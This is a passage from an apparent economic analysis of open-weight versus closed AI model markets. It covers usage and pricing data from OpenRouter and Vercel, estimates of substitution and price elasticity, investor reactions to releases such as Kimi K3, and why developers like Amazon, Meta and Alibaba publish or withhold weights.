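This comparison shows how people who leave differ from people who stay, so it would miss a serious problem that both groups share, as cost could be. It also gives little evidence about companies that tested an open model, found it too weak and never adopted it. The survey therefore supports the view that operational work drives users away, but it doesn't rule out quality as a reason others never start.

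### Nagle and Yue's puzzle

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) asked why customers pay so much more for closed models that score only slightly better. They collected daily figures for each model on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and matched them with scores from Artificial Analysis and LMArena. The scores came from tests of graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU Pro) and competition programming (LiveCodeBench), and from people's votes between anonymous chatbots.

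Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and took about 96% of the revenue. Tokens from open models cost 84% less on average, even though these models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA. Open models took 27 weeks to match the best closed score on that test in the first half of 2024, but only 13 weeks in the first half of 2025.

Nagle and Yue then estimated how much less customers used an open model than a closed one with the same price and scores. Their regression, for July 2025, was

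log(tokens) = a × log(price) + b × scores + c × open + error

where c measures the difference that openness makes. The estimates of c ran from about −1.0 to −2.1. Since usage is on a logarithmic scale, c = −1.0 means that an open model got e^−1.0, or 37%, of the usage of a comparable closed one, and c = −2.1 means 12%. Open models therefore had 63% to 88% less use than their price and scores would predict. The sample had between 82 and 264 models, depending on the tests included. In versions of the regression that let the effect of scores differ between open and closed models, the estimate remained large but was no longer statistically significant.

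For each week from June to August, Nagle and Yue simulated moving all of a closed model's tokens to an open model whenever the open one was cheaper and scored higher on a test. For example, Qwen 3 235B scored 0.75 on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.67 and cost $2.00 but was used far more. The switch would have cut customers' spending by 57% to 80% (median 70.6%), depending on the test and on which open model replaced the closed one.

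To extend the result from OpenRouter to the whole market, they multiplied 70.6% by $35.1 billion, their estimate of 2025 spending on model APIs, which they extrapolated from a Menlo Ventures survey. The result is their headline figure of $24.8 billion in unrealised savings. With other estimates of market size and of the possible cut, the figure ranges from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. Closed providers would lose most of that money as revenue, so the figure measures a gain to customers, not to the economy as a whole.

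OpenRouter handled only about half a percent of the market by this estimate. Nagle and Yue argue that open models are probably even more underused elsewhere, because gateway users are unusually willing to try them. This is plausible, but the data leave out self-hosted models, and counting them would raise the open share.

### Why buyers might pay more

Part of the saving comes from the simulation's assumption that an open model would use as many tokens as the closed model it replaces, although models differ widely in how many they need for a task. If the open models needed twice as many, the median saving would fall from 70.6% to as little as 41%, or about $14 billion. In Databricks' coding comparison, GLM 5.2 was only about a third cheaper per task than a closed model of similar quality.

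Customers could also have made some of the saving without leaving closed models. Nagle and Yue point out that many open models had closed rivals, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite, that were cheaper than the most popular closed models. Some of the apparent reluctance to use open models was therefore a failure to switch from an old model to a new one.

**Hidden costs.** The difficulties of self-hosting can't explain the puzzle, because every open model in the data was already running on a host's machines. OpenRouter customers could switch with little technical work, though they would still have to test the new model and rewrite their prompts. Suppose this takes an engineer a month, at a cost of about $16,700. A team that spends $1,000 a month on a closed model and saves 70% by switching would need two years to recover that cost, by which time both models would be long out of date. A team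 that spends $100,000 a month would need about a week. Switching costs are therefore a good explanation for small customers but a poor one for the large customers who account for much of the spending.

Benchmarks may miss what customers pay for. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that many of the most impressive advances in closed models feel "totally unmeasured on public benchmarks". None of the study's four tests measures how well a model carries out a long task in a large codebase, which is what coding agents do.

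This matters because Anthropic took so much of the money. In the week of 14 September 2025, it earned $2.7 million of the roughly $4.3 million that the ten largest developers earned through OpenRouter, or about 62%. If its share was similar over the summer, at least 46% of the estimated $24.8 billion saving must have come from replacing Claude models. If Claude was worth its price to those buyers, at most about $13 billion of that saving would remain.

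When failures are expensive, a model can be worth a much higher price even if it is better by too little for the buyer to measure. The buyer might still notice the difference over months of use.

Unmeasured quality is a weaker explanation when the work is simple. Dheeraj Pandey, chief executive of the software company DevRev, told Gillin that open-weight and frontier models were almost equally accurate on the enterprise tasks in DevRev's own benchmark. DevRev's business includes customer support, where many requests are routine.

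**Habit and lack of information.** Nagle and Yue compare closed providers to IBM, whose products a manager could once buy without fear of being blamed. In conversations with companies, they also met people who believed that using an open model would expose their data to competitors. Others thought that foreign operatives could intercept requests to a foreign model even if it ran on the company's own machines. These accounts are anecdotal, so they don't show how common such beliefs are. (Many of the open models that beat closed ones in the study were Chinese, and some buyers had security reasons for avoiding those.)

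Later usage suggests that habit was not the main barrier, at least among gateway users. Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about a fifth in mid-2025 to well over half in mid-2026. Better and cheaper open models had come out in the meantime, but customers with strong habits would have been slow to try them. Spending shifted much less. On Vercel's gateway, most of it still went to closed models in August 2026, although the heaviest users there were running dozens of models and must have known about the cheaper ones. This is consistent with customers sending routine work to cheap models and continuing to pay more where they think quality matters.

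A company may start with the strongest model to find out whether AI can do a job, then look for a cheaper one once the product works. If this is common, closed models' large share in 2025 partly reflected how new most AI products were, and that share should fall as the products mature. Open models' share of tokens grew in 2026, which fits this explanation.

SlashData's production rates seem to contradict it, since closed models reached production more often. But Nagle and Yue suggest that companies use open models during development, when mistakes do little harm, launch on a closed model, and later use open models again to cut the cost of an established product. Scott Likens of the consulting firm PwC told Kulp in August 2026 that open-weight models were among clients' top three topics, but reported seeing only experiments and no use at scale. Data on which models individual products used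 from prototype to maturity could resolve the question, but neither the survey nor the OpenRouter figures follow products over time.

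## Whether open models take business from closed ones or add to it

The growth in open-weight models' share of tokens could mean that customers are leaving closed models or using open ones for work they would never have paid a closed provider to do. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests both have happened. The leading American labs' closed models processed far more tokens on OpenRouter in July 2026 than a year and a half earlier, even though their share fell by more than half. But on Vercel's gateway, Google lost more than a quarter of its traffic in one month, and DeepSeek probably took some of it.

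### Substitution, expansion and segmentation

Substitution happens when a customer gives an open model work that a closed model would otherwise have done. Market expansion happens when an open model does work that no model would otherwise have done, perhaps because a closed one was too expensive. Segmentation means that open and closed models do different kinds of work, so a price cut for one barely affects use of the other. All three can occur in the same company. It might move its translation from GPT to Qwen, start using DeepSeek to label millions of old documents, and keep Claude for programming without considering an open model.

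To tell whether an open model takes business from closed ones or adds to it, a researcher has to know what customers would have done without the open model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) says the ideal experiment would give some customers access to a new model at random and withhold it from others. If the customers with access to an open model then used closed models less than the others did, the difference would measure substitution. If they used closed models just as much but ran more tokens in total, the open model would have expanded the market.

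Economists measure how customers respond to prices with the cross-price elasticity, the percentage by which use of one product rises when the price of another goes up by 1%. If the market were segmented into open and closed models, this elasticity would be much higher between two models of the same kind than between an open model and a closed one.

Demirer and colleagues had no such experiment, and most of the available evidence consists of gateway totals. Market share is a particularly poor guide to whether open models take business from closed ones. Suppose closed models process 80 billion tokens a month and open ones 20 billion. If open models gain 60 billion tokens of new work, closed models' share falls from 80% to 50%, although they still process 80 billion tokens. Their share also falls to 50% if 30 billion tokens move from closed models to open ones.

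### How a provider can lose share and earn more

A provider's revenue is the number of tokens sold in the market multiplied by the provider's share and its price per token. Suppose a closed provider sells 60 billion of the market's 100 billion tokens at $5 per million, for revenue of $300,000. A year later the market has grown to 300 billion tokens, and the provider sells 90 billion of them at the same price. Its revenue has risen to $450,000 even though its share has fallen from 60% to 30%.

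Rising revenue does not rule out substitution. If the provider would have sold 120 billion tokens without competition from open models, it has lost $150,000 in sales to them. Competition can also reduce revenue if the provider cuts its price to keep its customers, even if no usage shifts to open models.

Anthropic was in a similar position on Vercel's gateway in July 2026. Its share of tokens fell from about 32% in June to 29.8%, but total volume grew by 59%, so its volume grew by about 48%. Its share of spending rose from 61% to 65.1% while total spending grew by 37%, so spending on its models rose by about 46%. Claude Fable 5, which came back on sale that month, took 13.2% of all spending by Vercel's count. Even without it, spending on Anthropic's models rose by about 17%.

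The same thing happened on OpenRouter over a longer period. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimated that weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI rose from 0.34 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026, while their share of all tokens fell from 64% to 23%. This nearly forty-fold increase overstates how much the business grew, because new customers joined OpenRouter and agents use more tokens per job. But open models clearly gained share there without a net fall in closed-model use.

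### Google's losses and Kimi K3's gains

Google is the clearest case of a closed provider losing business. Its share of tokens on Vercel's gateway dropped from 24.0% in June 2026 to 10.7% in July. Total volume grew, but Google's models processed about 29% fewer tokens than in June, so market growth alone can't explain the drop in share.

Vercel reports that most of the token share Google lost went to DeepSeek, but its figures support this for personal-assistant apps and not for its gateway as a whole. In those apps, Google's share fell by more than half in a month while DeepSeek's more than tripled. Across the gateway, Google lost 13.3 percentage points and DeepSeek gained only two or three. The open-weight labs that Vercel tracks together gained seven points, so about half of Google's loss must have gone to other providers, such as OpenAI.

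Even for personal assistants, Vercel published only totals, not data on how individual customers changed their usage. One or two very large apps could have produced the whole shift. A big customer could also have left the gateway and kept using Google's models under a direct contract.

Vercel found that DeepSeek received almost none of the spending share that Google lost. This is consistent with customers switching from Google to DeepSeek if DeepSeek is much cheaper. If a customer replaces a dollar's worth of Google tokens with 20 cents' worth of DeepSeek tokens, Google loses five times as much revenue as DeepSeek gains. An open model's revenue can therefore be much smaller than the revenue its closed competitors lose to it.

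Kimi K3 looks more like a case of expansion, though the evidence is limited. Total use of Kimi models more than quadrupled in July. By the last week, K3 processed 82% of Kimi tokens, while use of the older Kimi models had fallen only slightly. Vercel concluded that the demand was "new rather than diverted". The figures show that K3 did not take its traffic from older Kimi models, but not whether its customers would otherwise have used Claude or GPT. Vercel also describes K3 and GLM 5.2 as the first open-weight models to do a meaningful share of the work that only closed labs' models had done before, which suggests at least some substitution.

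Vercel attributes the July figures to segmentation. It argues that buyers first decide how capable a model the task needs, then choose on price among models at that level, and that "DeepSeek and Opus were never competing". The figures for coding agents support this, since DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. But "never" is too strong, because a start-up cited by Taboga, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

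### Routing and switching costs

Routing means sending each request to the model that seems most suitable. A developer can write fixed rules, such as sending translation to DeepSeek V4 Flash and debugging to Claude Opus, or leave the choice to software that weighs expected quality against price. OpenRouter also chooses between hosts of the same model, and a developer can name a backup for when the first model is unavailable. Routing lets a customer move a tenth of its work to an open model without dropping its closed provider, so substitution can happen gradually.

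Large users spread their requests across more models than small users do. According to an edition of Vercel's index reposted on the forum Host Hunters, the smallest apps mostly ran a single model in May 2026, while most apps with more than a million requests used at least 11.

Demirer and colleagues found much less variety among companies on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Nearly half of the companies used more than one model in a given month by mid-2025, up from about a quarter two years earlier. Most of those using several models still sent over 90% of their tokens to one, which suggests they were trying the others out. Azure customers also had less to choose from, because it offered few closed models besides OpenAI's at the time.

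Teams on Vercel's gateway change their models often. Of the thousands that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models, and three in five changed at least a quarter. A quarter of teams cut their cost per token by more than 30%, while another quarter paid at least 20% more. Teams whose costs fell had typically been paying more than average, and those whose costs rose had been paying less. Random variation from month to month would produce part of this pattern.

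Individual models lose their traffic quickly. Cawley reports that most traffic on the gateway in November ran on models less than two months old. With a half-life of six weeks, a model keeps a quarter of its traffic after twelve weeks and about 5% after six months. But a customer that replaces one Claude model with the next keeps the same supplier, so fast turnover is weak evidence of movement between closed and open models.

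The return of Claude Fable 5 is also weak evidence that customers are disloyal. Its daily volume returned almost exactly to its level before the suspension, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. The model had been on sale for only three days in June, so most customers had had little chance to try it.

Vercel points out that changing models on its gateway takes one line of code, so nothing locks a customer in. That line only redirects the requests, though. Taboga lists other things that a customer may have to rebuild:

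- saved conversations, and the personal settings built up from them
- prompts and tests written around one model's habits
- connections to the company's other software, with their passwords and permissions
- coding agents such as Claude Code that are part of the process for checking and releasing software.

Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, expects open models to gain further as developers adapt coding tools to work with any model, according to Vaughan-Nichols. This implies that some customers stay with closed models more for the coding tools than for the models themselves.

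Customers can sometimes save money without leaving their provider. The average price of an OpenAI token on Vercel's gateway fell in July to 58% of its June level, because 85% of the volume OpenAI added went to GPT-5-Nano, a very cheap model. Anthropic had no comparable model then, and its cheapest cost about two-thirds of the gateway's average price per token. By November it also had a very cheap model, Haiku 5.5. Small closed models like these compete directly with cheap open ones for routine work.

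Open-weight developers may also lack the machines to serve everyone who wants to switch. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of launching K3 because demand exceeded its capacity, and other hosts could not offer the model until Moonshot released the weights.

### What new releases do to existing models

Demirer and colleagues compared use of the leading models on OpenRouter in the 20 days before and after each of six major releases in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, its customers switched from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose use fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed.

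Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model that Google had released earlier that month, seems to have expanded the market. Total use of OpenRouter grew roughly in line with use of the new model, and no competitor visibly lost traffic. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model released in August, did not immediately take usage from other models either. Yet open models' share of tokens fell from 45% in August to 25% in December, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to the popularity of xAI's models. Much of that drop may be due to growth in the total market rather than users switching away from open models.

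All six releases were closed models, so they are only indirect evidence about open ones. The method also works only if nothing else important, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, happened at the same time. A 20-day window would miss customers who take months to switch.

Open models' gains seem to last. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that use of open models jumped after major releases and stayed higher beyond the first weeks. It argued that open and closed models complement each other within the same systems, and that the open share had reached an equilibrium of roughly 30%. By June 2026, open models had about twice that share of OpenRouter's tokens. Developers may still combine the two kinds, but the division of work between them had not settled.

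### How customers respond to prices

If cheap tokens create a lot of new demand, use should rise by a larger percentage than prices fall. Demirer and colleagues tested this with 32,539 daily observations of open models that several companies host. The hosts serve the same weights, so differences in model quality can't distort the comparison. In simplified form, their preferred equation is

log(tokens) = a × log(price) + b × (speed and other features) + (model-and-day effect) + (model-and-host effect)

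The model-and-day effect controls for anything that changes demand for a model at all its hosts at once, and the model-and-host effect controls for each host's usual popularity for that model. The estimated price elasticity, a, is −1.11, with a 95% range of about −0.7 to −1.5. A host that cuts its price by 10% would therefore sell about 12% more tokens and earn about the same revenue.

Some of those extra tokens come from other hosts of the same model, so demand for AI as a whole must respond less to price. Demirer and colleagues conclude that price cuts probably don't increase total spending in the short run, though they may over several years as companies find new uses for AI. OpenRouter's software also picks the host for many requests, so the estimate partly reflects the software's rules. Regressions on OpenRouter data in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a blog post by whoisnnamdi, also give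 an elasticity of almost exactly one, with price explaining only 18% of the variation in token volume.

Unlike these estimates, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a 2026 student thesis by Lisk at New York University, compares open models with closed ones. It uses weekly data from August 2025 to February 2026. List prices of individual models hardly changed in that time, so Lisk combined 53 models into 20 products whose average prices did change. Each product covers one developer's flagship, mid-range or cheap models. Lisk then divided the products into an open group and a proprietary group, and used a statistical method called a nested logit to estimate how much more readily customers switch within a group than between the two.

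According to the estimates, a 10% rise in one product's price increases use of another product in the same group by about 1.3% on average, and use of a product in the other group by less than 0.1%. The effect is about 15 times as large within groups as between them (95% confidence interval 10 to 49). Another sign of strong competition among open models is that DeepSeek's share of their use fell from nearly 80% in early 2025 to 40% by the end of the year, as Qwen and other Chinese models gained ground (Tunguz, 2025).

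The thesis is weaker evidence of a divide between open and closed models than the ratio suggests. Lisk tested only that divide, and open models were usually cheaper too, so the real divide could be between cheap and expensive models, with GPT-5-Nano competing more closely with DeepSeek than with OpenAI's own flagship. A product's average price also changes when customers shift between the models in it, which makes cause and effect hard to separate, although Lisk used a standard correction for this. The result also depends on Lisk's assumption that OpenRouter handled half of the relevant demand. The method gave impossible results when the assumed share was a third.

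Low price sensitivity is also compatible with the large shift to open models later in 2026. A customer may ignore small price differences for months, then move a whole category of work once an open model becomes good enough for it. Lisk's data end before GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 came out.

### What share prices can and cannot show

A company's share price depends on the profits investors expect it to make, so a fall after a competitor's release may mean they expect the competitor to reduce those profits. The fall can't show whether they expect customers to leave or to stay at lower prices, and it isn't evidence that any customer has moved. Share prices also react only to what investors didn't expect. If a release would cut a company's value by 10%, and investors already thought the release 80% likely, the shares would fall by only about 2% when it happened.

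Taboga compared market movements around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3:

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| OpenAI, pre-listing futures | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic, pre-listing futures | No data | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
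| Zhipu | No data | −35.1% |

Taboga interprets R1's release as mainly news about how much computing AI would need. DeepSeek said it had trained the model very cheaply, so investors expected AI companies to need fewer chips. K3 was priced much closer to the leading closed models, and its release was mainly news that there was another strong supplier. Zhipu and MiniMax sold similar models and had few other businesses, while Alibaba could still earn money from its cloud and retail businesses. On this reading, investors expected K3 to hurt other open-weight developers more than Anthropic or OpenAI, which is what they would expect if the market were segmented.

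The figures are too rough to establish this. They are raw price changes over a few days, and Taboga presents them as descriptive rather than causal. The July window also included a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The futures for Anthropic and OpenAI trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where low trading volume may make prices unreliable. The percentages also don't show the sums involved. Alphabet is so much larger than Zhipu that a 6.5% fall in its shares is a far greater loss in dollars than a 35% fall in Zhipu's. Moonshot had not yet released K3's weights, so investors were reacting to a new paid service and a promise to release the weights.

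Bond markets provide a larger sample but even less evidence about competition, because yields reflect expectations about the whole economy and can't show which AI company gains customers. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied 23 open and 24 closed releases from late 2022 to 2025, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Yields on long-term US government bonds rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the median open release and fell by about as much around the median closed one. Investors may expect the two kinds of model to spread through the economy differently, or to lead companies to borrow different amounts, but the release dates may also have coincided with other news. Björkegren also looked at technology shares, but those results were too noisy to support a conclusion.

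Investors' expectations can also be wrong. Nvidia lost 17% of its value in January 2025 on fears that cheaper AI would need fewer chips. Yet its revenue for the three months to April went from $44 billion in 2025 to $82 billion in 2026, as the use of both open and closed models grew.

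## Why developers publish weights and how they are paid

Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models and earns money when people buy its chips to run any model, open or closed. For companies with no chips to sell, the reason to publish weights is less obvious. The computing used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost about $170 million, according to a Stanford estimate that Taboga cites, and Meta let people download the model for free. Matt Garman, who heads Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told analysts at the company's re:Invent conference in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," but Amazon published Ergo at the same conference a year later.

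RedMonk, which reported Garman's remark, calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model". A developer that publishes its weights has to earn money from something else, such as hardware, hosting or a paid service, or persuade investors that it eventually will.

### Free models and the products sold with them

Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. Suppose a company will pay up to $10 to have a batch of documents translated. If the model's owner charges $6, the company can pay at most $4 for the machines that run the model. If the model is free, the company can pay up to $10 for the machines. Customers can also afford jobs worth only $5 to them, which the $6 fee ruled out. The owner of the machines can sell more machine time at a higher price.

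The owner keeps this gain only if customers can't easily get similar machines elsewhere. Otherwise competition pushes the price back down, and customers keep the saving. Taboga argues that a company that controls a bottleneck benefits when everything around it becomes cheap, and finds the same pattern in the history of open-source software. Microsoft was openly hostile to the free operating system Linux, but later sold and supported it on its Azure cloud.

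Nvidia is the main supplier of AI chips, so it is well placed to gain from open models. If a model cost $500 million to develop and Nvidia kept half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, $1 billion in extra chip sales would pay for it. Those sales would equal about 1.2% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter ending in April 2026. Nvidia has also published the training data and methods for some Nemotron models. This helps other companies train their own models, which takes a lot of chips.

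But Nvidia would also gain from free models that other companies paid to develop, so the complement argument better explains why Nvidia wants open models to exist than why it makes them itself. IBM has a more direct reason to make its own. RedMonk points out that IBM sells consulting and software, and that a client who relies on IBM's Granite model is more closely tied to IBM than one who uses another company's.

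Amazon could also profit from other developers' models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025) announced models from seven developers, including Moonshot, MiniMax, Google and OpenAI. Ergo gives Amazon a further advantage. Mzekandaba's *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (2026) reported that Amazon designed it together with a new chip, Trainium3SR. Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second on Amazon's cloud, and 2,200 in a mode that Amazon is still testing with selected customers. These speeds depend on Amazon's setup, so customers who download Ergo may find it slower elsewhere.

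Second, Ergo's licence makes it hard for other large clouds to sell the model. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), anyone can run, modify and share Ergo without paying a licence fee. But a company with revenue above $20 million, the same threshold as in Kimi K3's licence, needs a separate agreement to offer the model as a service. Microsoft and Google would therefore need an agreement with Amazon to sell Ergo on their clouds, which makes the release easier to reconcile with Garman's remark.

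### Catching up, reaching new buyers and getting help

A developer that trails the leaders gives up less revenue by publishing its model, because few customers would have paid for it. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on AI models, told customers that Ergo was "not quite as good as the latest-generation closed-weight models", according to Millward. Ergo solved 65.4% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Amazon had not released a new Nova model in the year before Ergo, and DeSantis acknowledged that customers had been asking awkward questions.

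In July 2026, Thinking Machines, a start-up led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, was similarly frank about its first model, Inkling. Willison quotes the company as saying it was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed".

OpenAI was a leader in closed models when it released gpt-oss in August 2025, but it was catching up in open ones. eMarketer's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models* describes the release as a move to compete with Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. Earlier that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company was "on the wrong side of history" on open source. OpenAI kept its strongest models closed, as Google does. This fits the catch-up motive, since customers will pay most for the best model.

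Publishing gpt-oss also brought OpenAI's models to Amazon's cloud customers for the first time. Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's API on its Azure cloud, but GeekWire explained that these did not cover models under the Apache licence. Any cloud company could therefore sell gpt-oss, and Amazon offered it immediately. The licence did not require Amazon to pay OpenAI.

Publishing weights also helps developers reach buyers who won't send them data. Amazon says it published Ergo because customers wanted to run it on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. DeSantis added that customers wanted an American open-weight model because of concerns about security, regulation and continuity of supply. Reaching buyers who won't share data is probably a stronger motive for Chinese developers. An American bank that would never send documents to Moonshot's servers might use Kimi on Amazon's.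 Moonshot would then gain a user it could not have won directly, but it might not gain any revenue.

Developers can also hope that outsiders will help improve their models for free. Users of open-source software often send corrections to its owner to include in the next version. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works much less well for large models. Few outsiders can afford the computing needed to improve one, and the developer rarely sees feedback from people who use it through other companies. Outsiders do produce useful tests, software and fine-tuning methods, but closed developers can use those too.

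Publishing may also help with recruiting, because it lets researchers show their work and lets a new company demonstrate its team's skill. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Thinking Machines developed Inkling from scratch in less than nine months, which is good publicity for a young company. But pay and access to chips also attract researchers, so it is hard to tell how much openness adds.

### When publishing pays

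A simple calculation shows why these motives matter more to some developers than to others. Suppose a developer would earn a profit of m dollars per million tokens if it kept a model closed. Publishing the weights multiplies the model's total use by g, but the developer then serves only a share s of that use, at a lower profit of m′. The developer also earns k dollars from other products, such as chips, for each million tokens that anyone runs. Publishing is more profitable if

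g(s × m′ + k) > m + k

The figures below are invented, and the last column gives the growth in use at which the developer breaks even.

| Developer | m | s | m′ | k | Growth in use needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells only models, has a leading one, and lets anyone host it | $4 | 50% | $1 | $0 | 8 times |
| The same, but the licence keeps most large hosts out | $4 | 90% | $3 | $0 | 1.5 times |
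| Sells only models, has a weaker one, and lets anyone host it | $1 | 50% | $1 | $0 | 2 times |
| Has a leading model, lets anyone host it, and sells chips | $4 | 50% | $1 | $5 | 1.6 times |

The first developer has the least reason to publish its weights. A restrictive licence makes publishing much more attractive because the developer keeps more of the sales and faces less pressure to lower its price.

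The calculation leaves out the cost of training, which the developer has already paid before deciding whether to publish. That cost does affect whether it trains the next model. The calculation also leaves out the sales an open model takes from its developer's closed models and the chance that competitors will learn from the open model. According to RedMonk, some American developers are increasingly reluctant to publish because they fear distillation.

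### How open-weight developers earn money

**Their own API and apps.** Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, which projects its current subscription and other regular income over a full year, was $300 million in June 2026, according to Taboga. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing one leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Moonshot's income before Kimi K3 might therefore have barely covered one such system, ignoring the cost of serving customers.

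Chinese developers may spend less. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the base for R1, at $5.6 million, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Later analyses also questioned the company's claims about efficiency. Moonshot was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing in July at a valuation of about $30 billion, or 100 times its recurring revenue. It probably depends on investors for much of its training budget.

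A developer has no competition from other hosts until it releases a model's weights. Moonshot had 11 days of exclusive sales with K3 and 12 with K3.1 Pro. If use halved every six weeks from the first day, as it did at the rate measured on Vercel's gateway in November, the first 12 days would cover 18% of all the use a model ever gets, and the first 100 days would cover 81%. The true shares are probably lower, because use usually grows before it falls, but even a short delay can be worth a lot. RedMonk thinks delays once allowed time for safety reviews but are now mostly for commercial reasons.

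Moonshot couldn't take full advantage of its head start with K3 because it ran short of computing capacity. A developer with no spare capacity loses little when other hosts sell its model.

When other companies host a permissively licensed model and sell access to it, the developer usually gets nothing. A host such as Doubleword can undercut DeepSeek because it only has to recover the cost of running the model, while DeepSeek also has to pay for training the next one.

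A revenue-sharing agreement, like the one Moonshot sought for K3, would change this. At the maximum rate of 30%, Moonshot would receive $30 from every $100 of another company's sales and have no serving costs. If Moonshot spends $50 to serve $100 of its own sales, it keeps $50, so a sale by another host would earn it up to 60% as much as one of its own. However, Moonshot's bargaining position depends on its licence, whose legal force is uncertain.

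**Services built on the model.** Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines does not aim to make money from Inkling itself. The company sells Tinker, a tool for fine-tuning models, to customers such as the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. This is a small-scale example of the complement argument, since a good free model gives customers a reason to pay for fine-tuning. But Inkling's Apache licence also lets competitors sell fine-tuning for it, so Tinker has to be better or easier to use than their tools.

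**Other businesses and investors.** Advertising can pay for Meta's and Google's models, and RedMonk says Alibaba and Google have used theirs partly to attract cloud customers. Some Chinese developers also receive state support. Zhipu and MiniMax have few other businesses, and their shares fell much further than Alibaba's when Moonshot launched K3. This weakly supports Taboga's argument that selling a model is riskier for companies that don't also own distribution, infrastructure or customer relationships.

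Publishing weights therefore pays most clearly for companies that sell something other than models. For a company that mainly sells models, it looks more like a bet on future growth. Moonshot has shown that such a company can earn substantial revenue, but it has not shown that this revenue can fund a long series of leading models.

### Moves in both directions

RedMonk was tracking 96 models in late summer 2026 and classified 51% of them as open in some way. Several developers had recently changed their release policies, some becoming more open and others less.

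Meta has changed its release policy most often. It released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, waited 96 days after announcing Llama 3.1, and never released those of Behemoth. In spring 2026 it described Muse Spark as "not suitable for open sourcing". In August it promised the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Spark, but before releasing them it announced a newer version and promised its weights too. The "Muse Spark Open" in Amazon's December comparison solved 28.1% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test, less than half of Ergo's score. Meta has a large advertising business and can afford either policy, which may be why it switches so easily. Tan and colleagues warn that companies like Meta can stop publishing or tighten their licences at any time.

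Mira Murati, whose company Thinking Machines released Inkling, was at OpenAI when it held back GPT-2. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) cautioned that Inkling's release did not commit the company to publishing later models. Thinking Machines has since published at least one more, Inkling 2 Small, which Amazon's December comparison lists as open-weight.

Moonshot still publishes its best models, but it put more restrictions on K3 than on K2. In August 2026, Alibaba licensed the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8-Max under the Apache licence but put commercial restrictions on the 2.4-trillion-parameter version.

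Alibaba went further on 16 November 2026, when it launched Qwen4-Max without weights at $1.50 per million input tokens (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Stan contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. But according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max was the first model in the Max series with public weights. Qwen4-Max therefore looks more like a return to Alibaba's earlier practice after one exception. In its announcement, Alibaba did not mention weights for Qwen4-Max but promised to publish smaller Qwen4 models.

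Alibaba seems more likely to have closed the model to get customers onto its own cloud than to charge more per token, at least at first, since it cut the input price by 25%. Nvidia can profit from an open model wherever it runs on Nvidia's chips, but Alibaba earns nothing from hosting if the customer runs Qwen on Amazon's machines. For a cloud company, the complement argument can therefore favour a closed model, or a licence like Ergo's.

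Alibaba may also have thought that Qwen4-Max was good enough to sell without the publicity of an open release. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), the company said the model scored near the top of coding tests, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. However, it came first in only 4 of the 16 tests Alibaba published.

### What could end open releases at the frontier

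A developer's reasons for publishing weights could disappear as it catches up, because its best model becomes worth more as a closed product and the developer has less need for the attention that publishing brings. Alibaba's decision fits this pattern, but Moonshot's doesn't, because it published K3.1 Pro even though no open-weight model was stronger.

Funding for open models could also run out. Tan and colleagues argue that the cost of training puts the future of these models in doubt, and they want public institutions to help pay for them. RedMonk expects investors to ask open-weight start-ups harder questions about how they will make a profit. If Moonshot lists its shares, it will have to answer to many more investors.

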